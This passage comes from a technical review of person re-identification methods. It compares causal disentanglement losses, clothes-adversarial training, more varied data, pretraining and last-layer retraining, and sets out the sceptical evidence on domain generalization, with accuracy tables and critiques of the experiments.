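The adversary does not help on the original features, but it adds 1.6 points of rank-1 accuracy on restyled ones, or 2.7 if the test images are restyled too. Restyling the test images adds more, 4.0 to 5.1 points. This restyling first removes each image's own brightness and contrast, so it may help for largely the same reason as instance normalization (IN). Averaging several embeddings may also help by itself, and the paper has no control for that. On larger test sets, the full method reached a rank-1 accuracy of 85.6% on Market-1501 and 42.1% on MSMT17, against 83.3% and 32.0% for the paper's baseline,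 which uses plain adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues turned their causal graph into a method called DIR-ReID. One network extracts a list of numbers $s$ for the person, and another extracts a list $v$ for the recording conditions. Training combines four losses:

- The identity loss requires $s$ to identify the person.
- The indistinguishability loss pushes a classifier that guesses the dataset from $s$ towards equal probabilities for all datasets.
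- The dataset loss requires $v$ to identify the dataset.
- The recombination loss joins $s$ from one image with $v$ from other images and still requires the identity that belongs to $s$.

Equal probabilities are a better target than wrong answers. If there are two datasets and a classifier always names the wrong one, reversing its answers reveals the right one. The recombination loss approximates the causal formula given earlier by averaging over $K$ sampled conditions:

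$$P(Y \mid do(S=s_i)) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(Y \mid s_i \oplus v_k),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two lists. Since the conditions come from other images, they no longer indicate who the person is.

The ablation study, which switches the losses on one at a time, used three training datasets and a network that already had DualNorm. Average rank-1 accuracy on the four small test sets was 48.0% with the identity loss alone and 50.4% with the indistinguishability loss added. Adding the recombination loss instead left accuracy at 48.0% when nothing required $v$ to contain information about the dataset. Adding the dataset loss to the identity and recombination losses raised accuracy to 51.1%, and using all four losses raised it to 53.4%.

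The 48.0% result with uninformative $v$ is a useful control. Joining $s$ to arbitrary numbers also disturbs training but doesn't improve the result, so the later gain depends on what $v$ contains. This is good evidence that information about the dataset was still hurting performance after normalisation.

The gain in re-ID doesn't prove that the network relied on a shortcut, because another test in the same paper found a gain where no shortcut was available. The researchers trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, then tested on digits rotated by 75°. Every digit appeared equally often at every training angle, so the angle didn't predict the label. Accuracy was 46.4% with the label loss alone, 58.2% when training also separated digit from angle, and 61.9% with recombination. The methods made the network less sensitive to a nuisance factor at a value absent from training,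 and part of the re-ID gain could arise in the same way.

### Clothes-adversarial training

Clothing poses a harder version of the same problem. Gu and colleagues treat every outfit of every person as a separate class. Anna in a yellow raincoat is one class, Anna in a grey jumper is another, and Ben in an identical raincoat is a third. The outfit class $c$ then determines the person $y$, so for an embedding $z$ that contains no information about $c$,

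$$I(z;y) \le I(z;c) = 0.$$

Removing all information about the outfit class would also remove the information that identifies the person. When Gu and colleagues trained the network to make a clothes classifier fail, re-identification accuracy fell sharply.

Their own loss, CAL, makes only the outfits of the same person interchangeable. Each training step first updates a clothes classifier, which holds one vector $\varphi_c$ per outfit. It then keeps the classifier fixed and trains the embedding $f$, with $f$ and the vectors scaled to length 1, on the identity loss plus

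$$L_{CA} = -\sum_{c \in S^+} q(c)\,\log \frac{e^{f\cdot\varphi_c/\tau}}{e^{f\cdot\varphi_c/\tau} + \sum_{j \in S^-} e^{f\cdot\varphi_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $S^+$ contains the outfits of the person in the image, $S^-$ contains everybody else's outfits, and $\tau = 1/16$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when a picture of Anna in the raincoat moves towards the vectors for both her raincoat and her jumper, and away from Ben's. Her own outfits don't compete with each other, because each fraction compares one of them only with other people's.

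The weights $q(c)$ set how strongly the loss suppresses clothing. The outfit in the picture gets $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and each of the person's other outfits gets $\varepsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of outfits that person has. The paper uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05 for a person with two outfits. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss trains the network to recognise the outfit.

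The table gives rank-1 accuracy for the same ResNet-50 with different losses. "Reversed" is the version that tries to hide the outfit class altogether.

| Test | Identity loss | With triplet loss | With CAL | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC, same clothes | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 89.6 |
| PRCC, changed clothes | 45.6 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 19.3 |
| LTCC, standard test | 65.5 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 21.5 |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 28.1 | 34.7 | 40.1 | 9.2 |
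| CCVID, changed clothes | 77.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 50.0 |
| Market-1501 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 | not reported |
| MSMT17 | 67.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | not reported |

When people change clothes, CAL adds 9.6 points on PRCC and 12.0 on LTCC. But it also adds 11.9 points on MSMT17, where the training labels give each person a single outfit. With no second outfit to move features towards, CAL becomes another form of identity loss. It evidently improves the embedding for reasons unrelated to clothing, and these presumably contribute to its gains on PRCC and LTCC too.

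The triplet loss is a fairer baseline because it uses no clothing labels. CAL beats it by 6.6 points on PRCC, 5.4 on LTCC and only 0.6 on CCVID. Varying $\varepsilon$ on LTCC gives the most direct evidence that clothing matters, because it changes only the weights of the outfits and keeps the form of the loss. As $\varepsilon$ rose from zero, accuracy with changed clothes climbed quickly and then fluctuated, while accuracy with the same clothes generally declined.

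Removing clothing cues lowers same-clothes accuracy only slightly when the image holds other evidence. On PRCC, the loss appeared when the researchers cropped out heads and feet. CAL then scored 95.9% with the same clothes, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network, but it still did better with changed clothes, at 24.5% compared with 18.7%.

CAL doesn't need accurate clothing labels. For DeepChange, which has none, Gu and colleagues treated each recording date as a new outfit, and CAL raised rank-1 accuracy from 50.6% to 54.0% and mAP from 15.9% to 19.0%.

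### More varied data and pretraining

Developers can also weaken a cue by adding images in which it fails. Using the same four small test sets, Yang and Tian varied the training data for both their method and their baseline, which combines the identity loss with a plain adversary.

| Training data | Rank-1, baseline | Rank-1, their method | mAP, baseline | mAP, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
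| Three datasets | 49.7 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Four (with CUHK02) | 51.2 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 67.1 |
| Five (also with CUHK-SYSU) | 59.4 | 67.8 | 63.7 | 70.9 |

Training on two extra datasets raised the baseline's rank-1 accuracy by 9.7 points, slightly more than the method did, but raised its mAP by only 4.2 points, compared with about 7 for the method. Combining the two gives roughly the sum of their gains. The extra datasets also added 13,750 people, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from more varied data or from more people.

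Varying the right factor in the training data can help far more than adding a special loss. On Wan and colleagues' rendered people, the CAL loss raised mAP from 79.2% to 87.2% for a network whose training data already showed people in several outfits. The gain described earlier, from adding outfit changes and more cameras to the training data, was about five times as large.

Older forms of pretraining did little to improve accuracy on unfamiliar camera networks. In tests by Jia and colleagues, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 42.3% rank-1 accuracy over the four small test sets. The smaller MobileNetV2, trained from scratch, averaged 41.1%. DualNorm raised these averages to 62.7% and 57.6%.

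Pretraining on far larger collections has changed this. CLIP-ReID performs about as well as methods designed for new domains, and much of the recent progress in recognizing people who have changed clothes came from larger pretrained networks. Those networks also have more capacity, which may explain part of the progress. Special training still helped even with pretrained networks, with an average gain of 6.5 points for MINER (2026).

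Models trained on artificial images have so far more often matched than beaten those trained on real images, as in the 2025 results with GenePerson. Those results don't isolate the effect of any particular cue, because the generated set differs from real ones in its people, scenes and number of images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes a network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-50 as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set in which the background did not predict the type of bird.

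Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest score, rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps when it matches the bird. In another version, the network was trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and retraining the last layer on images that included mismatches raised it to 89.9%.

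These results qualify the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks ignore complex features when a simple one is enough. In similar tests with stacked images, Kirichenko and colleagues could often recover the complex feature from a network whose predictions didn't use it. Recovery worked well when the simple feature was right for 95% or 99% of the training images, but much less well in the hardest case, where the digit always matched whether the photograph showed a car or a truck.

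Retraining only the last layer also reduced reliance on backgrounds in networks trained on ImageNet, but it only partly corrected their bias toward texture over shape. When shape and texture indicated different objects, an ordinary network classified by shape in 21% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

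In re-ID, developers discard the classifier's last layer after training and search by the distance between embeddings. During training, the classifier can give almost no weight to a direction in the embedding that carries camera information, but the distance counts that direction in full. A cue that the classifier hardly used can therefore still harm a re-ID search.

The nearest equivalent is to learn a new distance on top of a frozen network:

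$$d(f,f')^2 = (f-f')^T M\,(f-f').$$

The matrix $M$ can shrink directions that represent the camera or the clothes. In the earlier example with Anna and the stranger, this would reduce the camera weight $b$. Training $M$ requires labelled images of the same people from different cameras or in different outfits, just as training the last layer requires images of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

The corrections in the previous section suggest that this would help somewhat, since they raised accuracy without retraining the network. But the CC model gained far more from corrections during training than from correcting its finished embeddings. Reweighting can't recover information about a person that the network never learned to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues tested only classifiers with fixed classes, so it is unknown how much $M$ would recover in re-ID.

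### The sceptical case

Outside re-ID, methods designed for unseen domains have a mixed record. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues) cites a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which found that no existing method clearly beat ordinary training on realistic tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warned against choosing a method's settings by their score on the test domain, because this gives the method information it wouldn't have in use.

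In 2022, Galstyan and colleagues looked for the reasons by splitting the error on new domains into four parts:

- the error on the training domains themselves
- the extra error that remains on the new domains even if somebody fits a fresh classifier to the embeddings there
- the extra error from requiring one classifier to serve old and new domains together
- the extra error because training, without access to the new domains, didn't find that shared classifier

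On artificially coloured digits, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable from each other, but new domains could still be told apart from them, and error on the new domains was usually above 80%. On tissue slides from several hospitals, greater invariance was associated with worse embeddings for new hospitals. The paper concludes that domain-invariant embeddings are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for success on new domains.

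They then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a classifier on the slides. Ordinary training gave an error of 7.0% to 7.7% at the test hospital, depending on one setting. Three special methods made almost no difference, with errors of 7.0% to 8.1%. The better features made a large difference, since a different network trained from scratch had an error of 28.7%.

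Re-ID results partly agree with this. Plain adversarial training added nothing in Yang and Tian's experiments and about 1 point in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The larger gains came from IN and restyling, which Galstyan and colleagues didn't test. Re-ID also discards the classifier, so only the quality of the embedding matters. Using the same features better, which helped on the slides, would require a new distance measure.

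The warning about settings also applies to re-ID. Jia and colleagues compared placements of IN on the four test datasets and kept the best one, so their gains are somewhat too high. But the effect doesn't depend on that choice, because rank-1 was still 3 to 20 points above the unchanged network with IN in one block fewer and no BN on the embedding. Yang and Tian also report that their chosen settings were the best on their test datasets. Gu and colleagues tuned CAL on LTCC and used the same settings elsewhere, so the gain on PRCC is more trustworthy than the one on LTCC.

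A newer test supports the sceptics when nobody knows the misleading cue in advance. Li and colleagues compared three special methods with ordinary training on five datasets, without using knowledge of the cue for training or tuning. The special methods did better in 6 of the 15 comparisons, worse in 8 and equally well in 1. Last-layer retraining, which could now balance the classes but not the backgrounds, scored 31.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 32.2% for ordinary training. These networks also had no pretraining, which explains some of the gap from the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported. The generative classifiers described earlier, however, beat ordinary training on all five datasets.

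Re-ID datasets usually identify the camera, and recording dates can substitute for clothing labels, so developers can target both cues for removal. Labels for light, sharpness and body angle are rarer, so the results of Li and colleagues are probably the better guide for those cues.
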